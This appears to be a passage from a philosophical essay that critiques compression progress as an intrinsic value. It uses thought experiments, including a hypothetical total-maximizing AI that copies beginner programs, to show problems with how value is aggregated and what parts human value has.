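The defender can answer that the theory should assess whole lives. The physicist has already made her progress and the student has yet to make it, so neither life need contain more of it. This removes the suggestion that ignorance is better than knowledge. According to CRCNA's *Lessing's Passion and Human Goodness*, the German writer Gotthold Lessing even said that if God held truth in one hand and the search for truth in the other, he would choose the search. But even if we assess whole lives, the understanding of the physicist at the rainbow still adds nothing to her life from now on. To give it value, the defender has to count understanding as a good too, which again risks making progress only a means to it. Ross's later view would be a compromise, since the physicist is intellectually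 active when she applies what she knows, even if she learns nothing new.

The same difficulty arises for a whole civilization. Yudkowsky describes a small fear that if he fully understood the algorithms of intelligence, every new problem would look like another case of applying them, and novelty would be gone. He compares himself to a conscious chess program that enjoys each game as new until it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine run at every move. He calls this a nightmare rather than a prediction. But if compression progress is the only good, a civilization that had learned everything it could would have nothing left to live for, even if its members still loved one another and enjoyed music. Personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty can both continue after learning stops, and G. E. Moore, in *The Ideal*, a chapter of his 1903 book on ethics, thought they were by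 far the most valuable things we know.

The defender's best reply is that the learning needn't stop. No computer program can answer every question in mathematics, so a mind with enough time and memory will always have something left to work out. Complete exhaustion is therefore unlikely, but progress can still slow down. If each discovery takes twice as long as the one before and saves the same number of bits, the progress made per century falls toward zero. The theory then implies that life in such a civilization gradually loses nearly all its value, whatever its members think, and that destroying them would eventually be almost no loss.

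### Summing over observers

Compression progress always belongs to a particular observer, so anyone who values it for its own sake must combine the gains of many observers to judge a world that contains them. The obvious way is to add them up. Suppose a physicist makes a discovery that saves her a million bits, while a computer starts 1,001 copies of a blank program, each of which saves 1,000 bits by working out the rule behind the multiplication table. The copies save 1,001,000 bits in total, more than the physicist, although they learn only what schoolchildren already know. The computer could then delete them and start again. An AI maximizing the total might therefore fill the world with beginners and never let them learn anything harder.

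The defender might count deleting a program as forgetting, which cancels what the program had gained. But human death would presumably count the same way, and then every life would add up to about zero once it ended.

It would be better to count only compression progress that is new to everyone than to add up every learner's gains. A thousand copies of one learner would then earn credit for the multiplication table once at most, and a physicist who made a new discovery would earn far more. But a student who understood calculus for the first time would add no value to the world, and neither would her teacher. Averaging everyone's gains instead of adding them would give the student credit, but it also implies that the world would improve if its slowest learners died.

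Other theories also run into problems when they add up value across individuals. A theory that adds up happiness may imply that an enormous population of barely happy people is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. A defender can fairly say that compression progress is no worse in this respect, but the problem is more likely to arise in practice, because software makes it easy to copy a beginner and give each copy a lesson already known to produce the gain.

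### Novelty among other values

Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most harm to the future. By boredom he means a wish for new insight. He roughly defines novelty as something learnable that earlier insights don't yet cover, which is close to Schmidhuber's definition of the interesting. He looks for novelty at the levels between breathing, which he considers too basic to vary, and forming beliefs from evidence, which he considers too central to who we are. A commenter on the essay doubts that most people want even that much novelty, since many are happy to go bowling or play the same racing game thousands of times.

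In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing a single component of human value can make the future nearly worthless. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. He also describes the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't certain that such a machine is possible, but he thinks a universe without anyone to witness it might as well not exist. This second case is a direct objection to valuing compression progress alone, because the machine could make enormous progress. Hurka similarly argues that a reliable thermometer matches the world, as a true belief does, but hardly makes the world better. If that is right, a file-compression program that improves doesn't make the world better in itself either.

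These examples show that discovery isn't enough for a good future, but it may still contribute value when the other components are present. How much it contributes depends on how values combine. If they add, the unconscious machine's discoveries are worth something, however little. If they multiply, as in a model MacAskill (2025) discusses in *Better Futures*, the machine's discoveries are worth nothing because the value for consciousness is zero. In a world of conscious beings, however, more discovery would then increase the value of everything else. Hurka's view also allows for this, since he thinks that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts.

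Ross's method can test the modest claim by comparing two imaginary worlds whose people are equally conscious, kind and happy. In one they keep making discoveries, and in the other they relive the same day and forget it each night. Many people would prefer the first world, which suggests that something about discovery is good in itself.

Now suppose that both worlds make equal compression progress, but people in one get it from science and people in the other get it from an endless supply of cipher keys. Most people would still prefer the world with science, most plausibly because science helps people understand the world they live in. The defender can still hold that compression progress is good when it brings such understanding to someone able to enjoy it. An AI that maximized only bits of compression progress would have no reason to ensure that either condition was met.
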